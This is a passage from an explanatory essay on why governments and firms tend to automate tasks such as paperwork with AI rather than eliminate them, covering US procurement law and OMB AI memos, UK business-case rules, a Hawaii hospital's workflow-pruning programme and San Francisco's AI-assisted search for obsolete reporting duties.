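Suppliers then respond to the office's request. They can't offer to abolish the quarterly form, since only the government can do that, and a supplier who suggested it would be giving up $90,000 a year in charges. The office can reduce this problem by describing the result it wants and leaving the method to the bidders. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), strongly encourages federal agencies to buy AI this way. A bidder could then propose fewer steps, but its proposal would still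 have to include something it can sell.

The budget can narrow the choice further, because money set aside for new technology will pay for the agent but perhaps not for the legal work of changing a regulation.

The people running the purchase may also lack the authority to change the rule. A contracting officer can choose between suppliers, but if the quarterly deadline is in a statute, even the head of the office can't move it. Vought required agencies to form a multidisciplinary team for AI purchases, and suggested including experts in purchasing, IT, security, privacy, civil rights, budgeting and law. The suggestions don't include whoever runs the programme, though an agency can add that person.

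In 1996 Congress authorised a pilot of "share-in-savings" contracts, in which the supplier pays for a project and keeps part of the savings. Such a supplier could earn money by getting rid of forms. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Information Technology Management*, a report for Congress updated in 2002, found that agencies had made little use of the pilot. Some observers blamed poor choice of projects, a lack of incentives for agencies and the difficulty of measuring what the work had cost before. Federal agencies do use similar contracts to save energy, where old utility bills provide the baseline, but few offices have a comparable record of what their forms cost.

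### The law behind the question

The pilot was a small part of the Clinger-Cohen Act, which replaced a 1965 law that had put the General Services Administration (GSA) in charge of federal computer purchases. By the 1990s, buying a computer system took so long that the system could be obsolete when it arrived. The new law let agencies buy their own technology and gave them new duties in choosing it.

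One of those duties comes close to "eliminate before you automate". Section 11303 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code requires OMB to direct each agency to analyse its missions and revise its processes "as appropriate, before making significant investments in information technology". Section 11313 puts the same duty directly on agency heads. Neither section mentions ending a task, but an agency can hardly revise a process properly without asking which of its tasks are necessary.

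The words "as appropriate" and "significant" give agencies a lot of discretion, and other parts of the law do less to encourage removal. Before investing in a new system, an agency must decide whether the private sector should perform the function the system would support, which only addresses who does the work. Section 11312 requires criteria for comparing "alternative information systems investment projects". Under that section, the licensing office would compare one AI agent with another, or with ordinary software, but not with an annual form.

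According to Government Executive's *Raines' Rules* (1997), OMB asked any agency considering a big technology purchase three questions. The first was "Does government need to do it?" The others were whether another agency could do it better and whether the agency had reengineered its process.

In October 1996 OMB's director, Franklin Raines, expanded these into eight criteria, which became known as Raines' Rules. Raines (1996) said in *Funding Information Systems Investments* that OMB would generally recommend funding major systems only if they met all eight. The first criterion requires the system to support a core function that the federal government needs to perform. The third requires it to support work processes that the agency has already "simplified or otherwise redesigned". The rest cover matters such as return on investment, pilots and sharing risk with the contractor.

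The first criterion is weaker than it looks because it applies to functions, which are much larger than tasks. Licensing businesses may well be a core function of government even if the quarterly form is pointless. The third criterion would screen out the form if somebody enforced it.

Raines also said that if an existing project didn't meet the criteria, OMB would consider letting the agency spend its 1997 and 1998 funds on redesigning the work. An agency could therefore get money for redesign, but it had to have a computer project before it could ask.

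### What agencies did

A month before Raines wrote his memo, GAO's *Information Technology Investment* (1996), an audit of five agencies for Congress, found that their procedures for choosing projects focused on justifying money for new ones. Four of the five didn't systematically check whether finished projects had delivered what their supporters had promised. Without such checks, an agency is unlikely to discover that it has automated a useless task.

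GAO wanted OMB to supervise how agencies made these choices. OMB replied that it would rather look at results than evaluate each agency's procedures and check that the agency followed OMB's guidance. That is reasonable in general, but it doesn't suit this rule well, because a system that processes 60,000 unnecessary forms quickly and accurately would count as having good results.

OMB followed up with *Evaluation of Agency Implementation of Capital Planning and Investment Control Processes* (1997), which told agencies to be ready to discuss how their major investments met the eight criteria, but to keep new paperwork to a minimum. Nextgov's *OMB, CIOs* (1997) quotes Ann Thompson Reed, the agriculture department's chief information officer, as saying that the rules had helped her explain the new requirements, but that the department was only beginning to build the systems to meet them.

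The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined the results four years after the memo. Its October 2000 findings, *Strong Executive Leadership*, are probably the best evidence on whether agencies redesigned work before automating it.

| What the agencies reported | Number of the 24 |
|---|---|
| They were improving or reengineering work processes | 21 |
| Some or all of their ten largest IT investments included such work | 18 |
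| They required it for mission-related work before a significant IT investment | Fewer than half |

Few agencies specifically reported that the improvements had come before the money, as the Act required. Some gave examples of automation and didn't mention redesign. Several cited their compliance with Raines' Rules as proof, but the committee pointed out that agencies could comply just by reporting whether they had begun to redesign the work. Raines' original wording required agencies to have already redesigned it, so the rule seems to have weakened in practice.

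The committee also criticised the justice and labour departments, among others, for examples in which the better process appeared to result from the new technology. This criticism may be unfair, since Ford's process also improved only once it had a shared database. An agency should work out the new process before it buys a system, but it often can't adopt that process until the system is running.

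Agencies reported all these figures to the committee, which thought many had given weak support for their answers. Fewer agencies may have redesigned their work first than said they did.

Other findings help explain the neglect. Ten of the 24 agencies had been through three or four chief information officers since the Act passed, and the education department had been through five. Two agencies had put other work aside to fix the "year 2000" problem in their computers. Many chief information officers had no say over smaller purchases. At the transport department, two branches that ran their own procedures accounted for about 90% of technology spending.

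### Did enforcement improve?

OMB's *Management of Federal Information Resources* (2000), a proposed revision of its main policy on information technology, copied the requirement for simplified or redesigned processes almost word for word from Raines' memo. OMB planned to cancel the memo once the revision was final.

Later audits don't suggest that anyone enforced it strictly. In 2006 GAO checked 29 of the business cases that departments had sent to OMB to justify their technology budgets, and found that much of the information lacked adequate support. In 2009 Congress imposed a tougher rule on the Department of Defense. Before spending more than $1 million on modernising a system, the department had to determine whether it had made the underlying process as streamlined and efficient as practicable. GAO reported in 2011 that the department was completing these assessments but hadn't verified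 their accuracy.

A 2014 law gave chief information officers more power over purchases. GAO examined 96 technology contracts at ten agencies for a 2018 report and found that these officers had reviewed and approved only 11 as OMB required. These audits looked at different rules, so they can't establish a trend, but in each case agencies had done much less than the rule required.

In March 2026 OMB tried again with *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology*, which requires chief information officers to report the contracts they approve. GovCIO Media's *White House Memo Centralizes IT Contract Oversight Under CIOs* explains that agencies must also share the prices they pay. According to *Cutting the Waste*, an official post about the policy, the aim is to end waste such as unused software and the same product bought at several prices. The policy should eliminate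 some purchases, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the work the software supports is necessary.

### Current rules for buying AI

Two OMB memos from April 2025, one on using AI and the other on buying it, still set the main federal AI policy. The White House list of OMB memos showed no replacement for either in July 2026.

OMB's memo on AI use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), encourages adoption. It requires large agencies to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI, and every agency to appoint a chief AI officer to promote it. The only work it requires agencies to eliminate is work that hinders AI, which it describes as "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation".

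Agencies must assess the impact of a "high-impact" AI system before they use it. A system is high-impact if people's rights, safety or access to services such as benefits depend heavily on its output. The assessment covers the system's expected benefit compared with the agency's existing processes, its costs, its effects on the public and the consequences of not using it. An official who wasn't involved in developing the system must review the assessment.

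These are useful protections, and an honest reviewer might ask why the task exists. But, as in the earlier worked example, comparing AI with the existing process doesn't show whether the work is worth doing. If the licensing office only wanted an agent to copy addresses, it probably wouldn't have to do the assessment. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt and MiDAS did, so systems like them wouldn't need the assessment either.

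Vought's procurement memo covers the process from identifying an agency's requirements to closing the contract. The agency must first list the system's risks and likely uses, but the memo has no step for deciding whether the underlying task is worth doing. The agency then researches the market, invites proposals, tests what suppliers offer and agrees terms that make it easier to change supplier.

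The memo comes closest to addressing task removal near the end of the process. Agencies should, as far as practicable, periodically evaluate whether the system is worth having, including what it costs to run. They should also set criteria for retiring it, which may include a change in the agency's needs. A manager could use either step to discover that nobody reads the agent's reports. However, the criteria apply to the AI system rather than the task, so an agency could retire the system and have its staff write the reports again.

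Later rules have mostly concerned how the AI behaves. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, a December 2025 memo requires the AI that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA then wrote a standard contract clause for agencies that have already decided to buy AI. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, lets the government suspend its use of a language model at any time, and gives suppliers seven days to report a change that makes a model materially less safe or accurate (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

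Agencies may not ignore the question of whether to remove a task, because Vought told them to read his memo together with other federal policies, and the Clinger-Cohen Act still applies. But an official who follows only the AI memos could carry out every step in them without considering removal.

### AI for a dollar

The Act applies to "significant" investments, and some AI now costs agencies almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants for $1 per agency for a year under OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. Google offered its own for 47 cents per agency.

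These were introductory prices, and the companies presumably hoped that agencies would pay much more later. An agency that builds its work around an assistant during the cheap year may find it hard to stop using it. The price also leaves out the costs of checking, errors and upkeep.

A price of $1 could also keep a purchase from getting much scrutiny, because officials are unlikely to demand a study of the agency's processes before it spends a dollar. Skipping the study on those grounds would be a mistake under Raines' Rules, which defined a major system by its importance to the agency's mission and its role in running programmes as well as by its cost. An assistant that thousands of officials use to write reports could qualify as a major system.

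However, OneGov weakens the argument that procurement rules lead agencies to automate tasks rather than remove them. Once an agency has a general-purpose assistant, its staff can give it a task without buying anything, so no purchasing rule applies. If they still automate useless reports, the cause must be something else, such as habit, an AI adoption target or fear of blame.

### Business cases in Britain

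British government departments must compare several options before spending a significant amount of money. The *Green Book*, the Treasury's guide to making these comparisons, requires a "business as usual" baseline, which means continuing the present arrangements. It also calls for a "do minimum" option, the least that would meet the essential need.

Neither business as usual nor the minimum option means stopping the task. For the licensing office, business as usual is staff typing 60,000 forms, and the minimum might be a scanner. The annual form would be considered only if somebody added it to the list of options.

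The method makes that easier than a request for bids would. Officials have to explain what they want to achieve before they choose how to do it, and then draw up a long list of options that differ in scope as well as technology. "Collect the form once a year" fits because it changes the scope. The *Green Book* also covers changes to regulations, so the office could use the same method to appraise a new filing rule that involves no purchase.

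As in America, practice can fall short of the guidance. A Treasury review in 2020 found that many business cases didn't properly show how the proposal would serve the government's objectives. If officials have chosen the AI system before they write the case, they include the other options only to reject them.

Britain's guidance on AI has the same gap as OMB's. One of the ten principles in the government's *AI Playbook* (2025) is to use the right tool for the job. An official who follows it might well choose a simple script over an AI agent, which would often be an improvement, but the principle doesn't cover whether the job needs to be done at all.

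This table summarises how each set of rules treats the option of stopping a task.

| Rules | What the buyer must consider | Is ending the task an option? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinger-Cohen Act | Revising processes before significant spending | Implied, but not named |
| Raines' Rules | Whether government needs the function, and whether the agency has redesigned the work | Implied, and a condition of funding on paper |
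| OMB memo on AI use | AI compared with the existing process, for high-impact uses | Not named |
| OMB memo on buying AI | Suppliers, risks, and later the value of the system | Not named, though changed needs can end the system |
| GSA contract clause | Terms for AI that an agency is buying | No |
| UK *Green Book* | Several options compared with business as usual | Allowed, but not required |

### Private firms

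Much less is known about how private firms buy AI, because they seldom publish their rules or business cases. Firms have some advantages over governments, since they can usually change their rules without asking a legislature, and they can spend their budgets on a consultant who redesigns the process instead of a supplier who automates it.

Most organisations that use generative AI don't seem to redesign their workflows much. In a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in March 2025, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. McKinsey sells advice on redesign, and the survey didn't cover how many tasks organisations had dropped or what happened during a purchase. The share may also have risen a good deal since then.

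Suppliers' pricing can discourage removal in the private sector too. Intercom, which makes customer service software, introduced a charge of 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolves. If a confusing bill causes 10,000 queries a month, rewriting it would save the client up to $9,900 a month in charges and reduce Intercom's revenue by the same amount. The client therefore can't count on Intercom to suggest the rewrite.

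### Is procurement really to blame?

Procurement rules often block automation, which is the most obvious objection to the idea that they favour it. When the White House announced the two AI memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and "outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes agencies and suppliers struggling to navigate AI guidance added on top of older purchasing rules. The 2026 policy on contract approvals could add to the delay. A commentator in GovCIO Media's *OMB Memo Forces Agencies to Rethink Procurement Oversight* warned that the policy would fail if approvals became a bottleneck.

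This evidence shows that buying AI is slow and difficult, but not that the difficulty leads anyone to remove a task. If the licensing office gives up on the purchase, its staff will probably go on typing 60,000 forms. Slow procurement favours leaving things as they are, but when organisations do make changes, they may still favour automation over removal.

A better objection is that removal needs no purchase. If the licensing office had switched to an annual form, it would have left no tender, contract or business case. Someone who searched government contracts for removed tasks would find almost none, even if agencies removed thousands every year, so their absence from procurement records proves very little.

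Governments also have other rules for removing work. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people has to certify that it needs it, and OMB's approval lasts for three years at most. A federal version of the quarterly form would therefore have to pass that test at least every three years. The present administration also has a programme for cutting regulations. It may be sensible to let the people who make the rules decide whether a form is needed, since a purchasing officer isn't well placed to judge whether it prevents fraud.

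That division of labour works only if someone connects the two decisions. Otherwise, an official can renew a form while a colleague prepares to spend $180,000 a year on an agent to process it, with neither aware of the other's decision. The purchase is a good time to ask whether the form is needed, because somebody has just worked out what processing it costs. It's also one of the last easy opportunities, since afterwards the office has a contract to pay for and a new system to defend.

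The argument that procurement rules favour automation over removal is therefore fairly good as an account of how purchases work, but the evidence for the size of the effect is weak. The Senate findings show that many agencies didn't require redesign before they bought, but not that procurement rules caused this. The agencies may instead have lacked time, stable leadership or interest. A legal duty to revise processes also had little effect, which could suggest that the wording of the rules doesn't matter much.

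### How to measure the tilt

No published study seems to have measured directly whether purchasing rules make people less likely to remove a task. A fairly cheap experiment could. Researchers would give procurement officials and programme managers the same file about an office with a backlog and ask what they would recommend. Half would fill in a normal purchase request, and half would fill in a neutral form whose only question was how to deal with the backlog.

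If 15% of the people with the neutral form recommended removing the task, compared with 5% of those with the purchase request, the difference would be due to the purchase request. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the researchers would need about 140 people in each group. A third group could get a purchase request with one extra question, "What would happen if nobody did this?", to test whether that small change is enough to make more people recommend removal.

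The task should be useless in half of the files and protective in the other half, with clues that let a careful reader tell which. If it were useless in every file, the researchers would count every removal as a success. A form that leads people to drop a pointless report is an improvement only if it doesn't also lead them to drop a fraud check.

Researchers could also study past purchases. Many agencies require a full business case only above a certain cost, so the tasks behind purchases just above that limit should be similar to those just below it. If writing a business case leads officials to consider removing a task, more of the tasks just above the limit should have ended or shrunk than of those just below it. But officials sometimes split a purchase to stay under the limit, which would make the two groups less alike.

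An agency could test this itself by adding the extra question to a random half of its real requests for AI. A year later, it could check which tasks had ended, what that had saved, and how many tasks it had needed to restart.

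## How can an organisation find the tasks it could remove?

An organisation can find removable tasks by asking the people who do them, by tracing each task to the rule behind it, or by searching its written rules with AI. Hospitals and governments that tried these methods found many tasks they might remove. Deciding which of them were useless was harder. In San Francisco, for example, lawmakers restored several reporting duties that the city's lawyers had proposed to cut.

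### Asking the people who do the work

In October 2017 Hawaii Pacific Health, which runs four hospitals, asked its employees to nominate anything in its electronic health records that was badly designed, unnecessary "or just plain stupid". It called the programme Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Hawaii hospital system develops smarter workflows by eliminating 'stupid stuff'*, the organisation nearly called it "administrative simplification", but its chief quality officer, Melinda Ashton, thought staff would respond better to a blunter name.

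About a year later, Ashton (2018), in *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff*, reported what had happened to 188 requests from nurses and doctors.

| Status | Nurses | Doctors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 68 | 19 | 87 |
| In progress | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| With a working group, or not started | 33 | 13 | 46 |
| Not possible | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The organisation had carried out 87 of the 113 requests it had settled (77%). *'Stupid' Program Gets Results* (Chavis, 2019) describes the 87 as approvals to eliminate documentation, but some of the changes only made a task quicker. For example, nurses who cared for newborns used to click three times whenever they changed a nappy, because the record treated the baby as an incontinent patient, and now they click once.

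Other changes did remove work. A nurse who looked after adolescents asked why the record had a row for the state of the patient's umbilical cord. The row should have disappeared once a patient was 30 days old, but nobody had set that up. An emergency doctor asked why staff printed a summary of each visit and then scanned it back into the system. He hadn't noticed that the patient signed the printout before staff scanned it. Ashton's team asked its lawyers and other health systems whether the hospitals needed the signature, found that they didn't, and dropped it. So a nomination can be worth following up even if the person making it has misunderstood the task.

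The programme's most famous removal was the "rounding row", where nurses and nursing assistants clicked to record each hourly visit to a patient. Ashton estimated that this took up about 1,700 nursing hours a month across the four hospitals, at 24 seconds per click. That implies about 255,000 clicks a month, or one an hour for roughly 350 patients, which seems plausible.

The 1,700 hours are therefore a monthly estimate of time spent, not a measurement of time saved. Epic (2019), which supplies the record system, described them as hours "saved", once as a monthly figure and once with no period. The estimate also depends heavily on the 24 seconds, which is a long time for one click. At five seconds, the total would be about 350 hours. Ten full-time nurses work about 1,700 hours in a month, but even if Ashton's figure is right, the hospitals couldn't have managed with ten fewer nurses, because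 the nurses got the time back 24 seconds at a time.

The hospitals kept the hourly visits and removed only the row where nurses recorded them. Managers had added the row to find out whether the visits were happening, but nurses clicked it by rote, and some didn't know what they had documented. An AI agent could have filled in the row, but the record would have been just as unreliable.

Ashton's team was more careful with full physical assessments, which some units required nurses to document several times in a 12-hour shift. The team compared each unit's practice with published standards, kept the frequency in units that matched the standards and reduced it in the others.

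The team also removed 10 of the 12 alerts that doctors saw most often. Nobody had formally nominated these alerts, but doctors were ignoring them, which an organisation can often see from its own records. However, an alert is a protective task, and a doctor who dismisses it 99 times might act on it the hundredth time. Ashton doesn't report how often doctors had acted on the ten alerts, or whether anything went wrong after the team removed them.

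Mogensen thought that people who had done a job for years would struggle to see that it could be eliminated. The nurses in Hawaii easily identified such tasks, but Ashton told Fierce Healthcare that some very good nurses had done pointless tasks for ten years without mentioning them. They seem to have needed someone to ask them more than they needed an outsider to find the tasks.

People who do a task know how much time and effort it takes, but they may not know who uses the result. Staff nominated some documentation that was necessary for patient care or for complying with regulations, and the organisation kept it and explained why. People also have little reason to nominate a task that makes up most of their job, so an employer that wants honest nominations probably has to promise that nobody will lose their job because of one.

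### Tracing a task to its rule

One English hospital required staff who cycled to work to sign a book at the front door, and it kept hundreds of full books in labelled boxes. Zoe Radnor, a business school dean studying the hospital, asked why, but nobody knew. The first books dated from the Second World War, when staff who cycled earned extra food rations for saving fuel. Britain ended food rationing in 1954, so the book had been useless for more than half a century.

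*Breaking the Rules for Better Care* (Berwick, Loehrer and Gunther-Murphy, 2017) uses this story to introduce a larger search for pointless rules. Twenty-four North American health organisations spent a week in January 2016 asking patients and staff which rule they would break or change to improve care. They collected 342 rules, which staff at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement sorted by origin.

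| Origin | Example | Rules | Share | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or misunderstanding, with no real requirement behind it | No drinking water at nursing stations | 57 | 16.7% | Managers, by correcting the mistake |
| The organisation's own rule | Restricted visiting hours | 211 | 61.7% | Managers |
| Law or regulation | Medicare's three-day rule | 74 | 21.6% | Legislators or regulators |

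The regulation people complained about most, by far, was the three-day rule, which makes patients spend three days in hospital before Medicare will pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. But managers already had the power to change 78% of the rules, more than the organisers had expected.

That 78% isn't the share of hospital work that managers could drop. Some of the most popular suggestions, such as offering more same-day appointments and helping patients to walk more often, would create work. The rules were ones that people disliked, and nobody tested whether they were useless. The staff who sorted them couldn't always tell whether a rule was a habit or a legal requirement.

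Sorting tasks by origin is still useful because an organisation's next step depends on the origin. The organisation can end a habit by reading the regulation that everybody thought required it, and it can change its own rule at a meeting. If the requirement comes from outside, as prior authorisation does, a clinic may have to keep complying while it argues for a change.

Governments sometimes look for pointless requirements by following what a member of the public has to do to get a service. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* describes *sludge audits* by 16 governments in 14 countries. Sludge is friction that makes a service harder to use without good reason. Not all friction is sludge. As the NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* points out, nobody should be able to delete all the files on a computer with one click.

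The Dutch government carried out an early national audit of this kind, for businesses instead of individuals. In the early 2000s it estimated what firms spent on supplying information that the law required. For each duty it calculated:

yearly cost = hours per filing × hourly wage × number of firms × filings per year

A form that takes two hours at €40 an hour, and that 10,000 firms file four times a year, costs €3.2 million a year. The total for all duties was about €16.4 billion a year, and by 2007 the government reported cutting this by roughly a quarter, though many businesses said they had hardly noticed. Part of the reduction came from putting forms online, which is closer to automation than removal. The formula also doesn't measure how useful the information is, so it can identify expensive duties, but somebody still has to find out which of them are useless.

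### Searching a city's laws with AI

These methods work only for tasks that somebody can name. San Francisco didn't have a complete list of the reports its laws required. Its municipal code and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, run to nearly 16 million words. According to Apolitical, one department asked the City Attorney's Office for help finding its own outdated reporting duties, and the office decided to look for every reporting duty in the city.

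It worked with Stanford's RegLab, which had built an AI tool called STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant. A simple keyword search doesn't work well on laws, because they use the same word in different senses and may define a term hundreds of pages from where it appears. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, explain how STARA deals with this:

1. Software splits the code into its smallest numbered parts, then combines them into passages of about 1,000 words.
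2. It adds the context that each passage needs, such as headings, definitions from elsewhere and the start of any sentence that continues across several numbered parts. Section 41.4 of the city's Administrative Code, for example, defines terms for the whole of Chapter 41.
3. The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into a detailed test.
4. A broad keyword filter picks out several thousand passages that might match.
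5. A language model applies the test to each passage, gives its reasons and extracts details the user has asked for.

In a related search for the city's commissions and committees, STARA found all 111 that officials already knew about and 33 more. Apolitical reports that this took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents, compared with an estimated $3,000 for a search by hand. When researchers checked a sample of 50 results, 94% were correct. It's harder to know what STARA missed, because the list of 111 came from people who probably used keywords too, and both searches could have overlooked the same committees.

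The search found 528 duties to report. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) describes what the city proposed to do with them.

| Reporting duties | Number |
|---|---|
| Found in the city's laws | 528 |
| Open to change by an ordinary city law | 488 |
| Proposed for deletion | 140 |
| Proposed for merging, simplifying or less frequent reporting | 34 |
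| Left alone | 314 |

The city set aside duties in its charter and in voter-approved measures because it couldn't change them with an ordinary law. It also set aside duties it had recently removed or was already revising.

People, not STARA, chose the 174 duties to change. Lawyers checked every result by hand, and the City Attorney's Office then asked departments which reports they no longer wrote, which they could merge with others and which no longer served a purpose. One duty required a report every two years on newspaper racks, although the city had removed its last rack. Another required quarterly reports from a redevelopment agency dissolved in 2012. The office left reports on matters such as public spending unchanged.

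STARA saved a great deal of time on searching, but Apolitical says that the checking, consultation and drafting took about as long as they would have without AI. The time saved may still have been what made the project feasible. In *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), City Attorney David Chiu says that without STARA this was "likely a project we would never have undertaken".

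The 174 proposed changes would eliminate fewer than 174 tasks, because departments had already stopped writing some of the required reports. Deleting those requirements saves almost no work, but it means that staff who skip the reports are no longer technically breaking the city's code. The City Attorney's announcement gives no estimate of the hours that the changes would save.

### The vote on a 362-page bill

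The proposal took more than a year to reach a vote and by then filled 362 pages. In June 2026 Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, who rarely comments on legislation, told a committee that combining so many changes in one document was bad for the public. Mission Local reports that the official summary left out some changes, and that Calvillo and a member of her staff couldn't always tell what the bill changed.

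Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to help her understand the bill. She agreed with most of it, but asked whether the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. The board postponed the vote by two weeks.

During those two weeks, the bill's sponsor, Board President Rafael Mandelman, worked through the concerns, and the final version restored several duties. According to Mission Local, the police and the district attorney would still have to share data on domestic violence with the Department on the Status of Women. The amendments also brought back reports on sexual harassment and on how many small businesses the city's case managers had helped.

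The bill passed by 7 votes to 4 in July. Under one change that survived, the city will audit its own surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits protect civil liberties. Supervisor Shamann Walton wanted the board to split the bill into smaller ones. Melgar still supported the bill's substance but voted against it because of the process.

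The restored duties suggest a weakness in how the city chose which duties to remove. It consulted the departments, which know best how much work a report takes. But the police share domestic violence data that another department uses. It is unclear from the published accounts how that duty came to be on the list. Asking each report's recipient, by name, would be an easy way to catch such cases before a vote.

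A single large bill also forced supervisors to accept or reject newspaper racks and surveillance audits together. The city could have put the clearly obsolete duties in one bill and the disputed ones in another. This would have taken more meetings, but the first bill would probably have passed with little argument.

### The fifty-state search

RegLab then searched the laws of all fifty states, about 500 million words, and found 47,305 possible reporting duties (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026, *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*).

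The count depends on what qualifies as a report. The researchers looked for substantial written reports that a state's executive branch must send to state officials or publish. When they checked the results against California's own incomplete list, the search had found 92% of the reports it should have found. A broader definition raised this to 97%, but it also raised the number of possible duties in California from about 3,800 to more than 14,000, many of them routine exchanges of information. An organisation that tries this has to choose between missing a few tasks and making its staff read thousands of false leads. Missing a few seems the smaller problem for a first attempt.

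California had about 700 reporting duties in 2000, and the number has since grown by more than 400%. The researchers counted from the current code, which omits duties the state has deleted, so the true growth is somewhat lower, by an unknown amount.

The number of legal duties also overstates the number of reports. California's housing department writes one 163-page annual report that satisfies 24 duties, so removing 23 of them might save less than a day's work.

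Of 797 recurring reports that California agencies should have filed by August 2025, 239 (30%) had no filing date in the state's database. Agencies may have written some of these without sending them to the office that keeps the database. But where an agency did skip a report, the state has unintentionally tested what happens without it. Officials can ask whether anyone noticed that the report was missing, which takes much less work than writing it.

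The researchers also asked agencies what individual reports cost. The most expensive in the survey of California's Government Operations Agency was the state's annual IT strategic plan, which took 3,500 staff hours and cost about $871,700. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) mentions this cost but not that people downloaded the plan more than 31,000 times in eight months, which works out to about $28 a download. A quarterly report on jet fuel tax costs only $2,251 an issue, but people download it five times a year, so each download costs about $1,800.

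An agency that looked only at cost would therefore have picked the wrong report. Downloads aren't a reliable measure of value either, since one of those five readers might use the jet fuel figures to forecast tax revenue. But with so few readers, the agency has very few people to ask whether they need the report.

In Maryland, staff at four agencies marked nearly 20% of their combined reports for removal or merging. As in San Francisco, most reports went unmarked. One of the marked reports covered a heating-oil tank programme that had closed, and others repeated information that the state already published elsewhere. Staff defended reports that brought in federal money or contained information available nowhere else.

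Ho and colleagues also propose a way to make useless reports easier to find in future. Under their model law, a new reporting duty would expire after five years unless the legislature chose another date or renewed it, and would also end when the programme it covers ends. Such a rule could help the US Federal Reserve, which still writes a yearly report on a dollar-coin programme that stopped in 2012, and has told Congress that it receives no questions about it. But a useful report could also lapse because everyone was busy with something else.

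California is turning some paper reports into online dashboards. These may well give readers better information, but someone has to maintain them, so it makes sense to check first whether anyone read the paper reports.

Searching laws suits governments because so much of their work starts with a written rule. A company could search its policies and contracts in the same way, but it would have to ask people to find tasks that aren't written down there, such as the bicycle book or a sales report that an analyst sends out every month because the previous analyst did.

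### Questions to ask about each candidate

Someone has to examine each task on the list, whichever method produced it. The following questions work best in order, because answering the early ones often makes the later ones easier.

1. Who uses the output? Ask the people who receive it as well as those who produce it, and look at download or access records. Include users outside the organisation. If the only answer is "management", find a manager who has opened it.
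2. What decision does it change? Ask each user for the last time they did something differently because of it. If a task is meant to catch a rare problem, nobody may have a recent example, so ask what it would catch and what would happen if nobody caught it.
3. Which rule requires it? Find the actual text. The rule may not exist, may require something simpler or may cover a programme that has ended. Hawaii Pacific Health could drop its patient signature because somebody asked the lawyers.
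4. Who can end it? Name a person or a body with the authority. If a regulator has to agree, the organisation may have to keep the task for now, and should at least avoid spending much on automating it.
5. What would show that it was missed? Write this down before stopping the task, with the name of someone who will look and a date for looking. Otherwise silence will look like success.

A lack of complaints can also make a useful task look unnecessary. San Francisco's planning department once published a housing report that overstated evictions by about 1,600 homes, an error of 40%, and Ho and colleagues say that nobody noticed. That suggests the report had few careful readers, but the city may still have a use for accurate eviction figures, and a correct version might have been worth reading.

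The table gives plausible answers for two of the tasks described above.

| Question | The rounding row in Hawaii | San Francisco's yearly surveillance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the output? | Managers, in theory | Supervisors and residents |
| What decision does it change? | Probably none, since the clicks were unreliable | Whether the city restricts or stops using a technology |
| Which rule requires it? | The hospitals' own | A city law |
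| Who can end it? | The hospitals' managers | The Board of Supervisors |
| What would show that it was missed? | Patients waiting longer for a nurse | Misuse that a yearly audit would have caught sooner |

The hospitals could drop the row based on the second answer, and would probably hear about any longer waits within weeks. The audit is a harder case because misuse of surveillance might stay hidden for years, so the city would learn very little from a short trial without the audit.

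## What goes wrong when tasks are removed?

When removing a task goes wrong, it is usually because the task was preventing something that nobody was looking for, or because an organisation cut the staff and left the work. Boeing dropped aircraft inspections and later had to bring many back. The US government dismissed people in 2025 and then asked some of them to return. In the 1990s many companies redesigned their processes without thinking much about the people in them. These failures have enough in common to suggest some precautions, though they don't show that removal is generally a mistake.

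### Chesterton's fence

The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces the advice known as Chesterton's fence to the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. In the book, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think. He may get permission to destroy the fence once he can say what it is for.

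Chesterton's principle requires people to understand why a fence exists before removing it, but doesn't presume that the fence is worth keeping. Muehlenberg (2022), in *On Chesterton’s Fence*, quotes a longer passage in which someone who knows how an institution arose may conclude that its purposes were bad, or that they "are no longer served". Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton’s Fence* makes the same point about regulation. Removing the English hospital's bicycle book is easy to justify by this standard, because the book was introduced for wartime rationing, which has ended.

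The rule works less well when nobody can find out why a task was introduced. Read strictly, it would then protect the task for ever, and the organisations with the worst documentation would have to keep the most work. In an online discussion, *The problem with Chesterton's fence*, one contributor applied the rule to itself, arguing that modern societies regularly discard old practices without fully understanding them. Since this habit has worked fairly well, though the contributor admitted the evidence was informal, Chesterton's logic implies that nobody should interfere with it. Another contributor replied that good safeguards tend to look useless, since a house with strong locks has no burglaries.

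The same discussion includes the idea that useful fences attract more defenders, so the ones that are easy to remove are probably the least useful. That seems right for a task like writing a report with regular readers, but it's a poor guide to a check that protects customers who have never heard of it, because they can't defend it.

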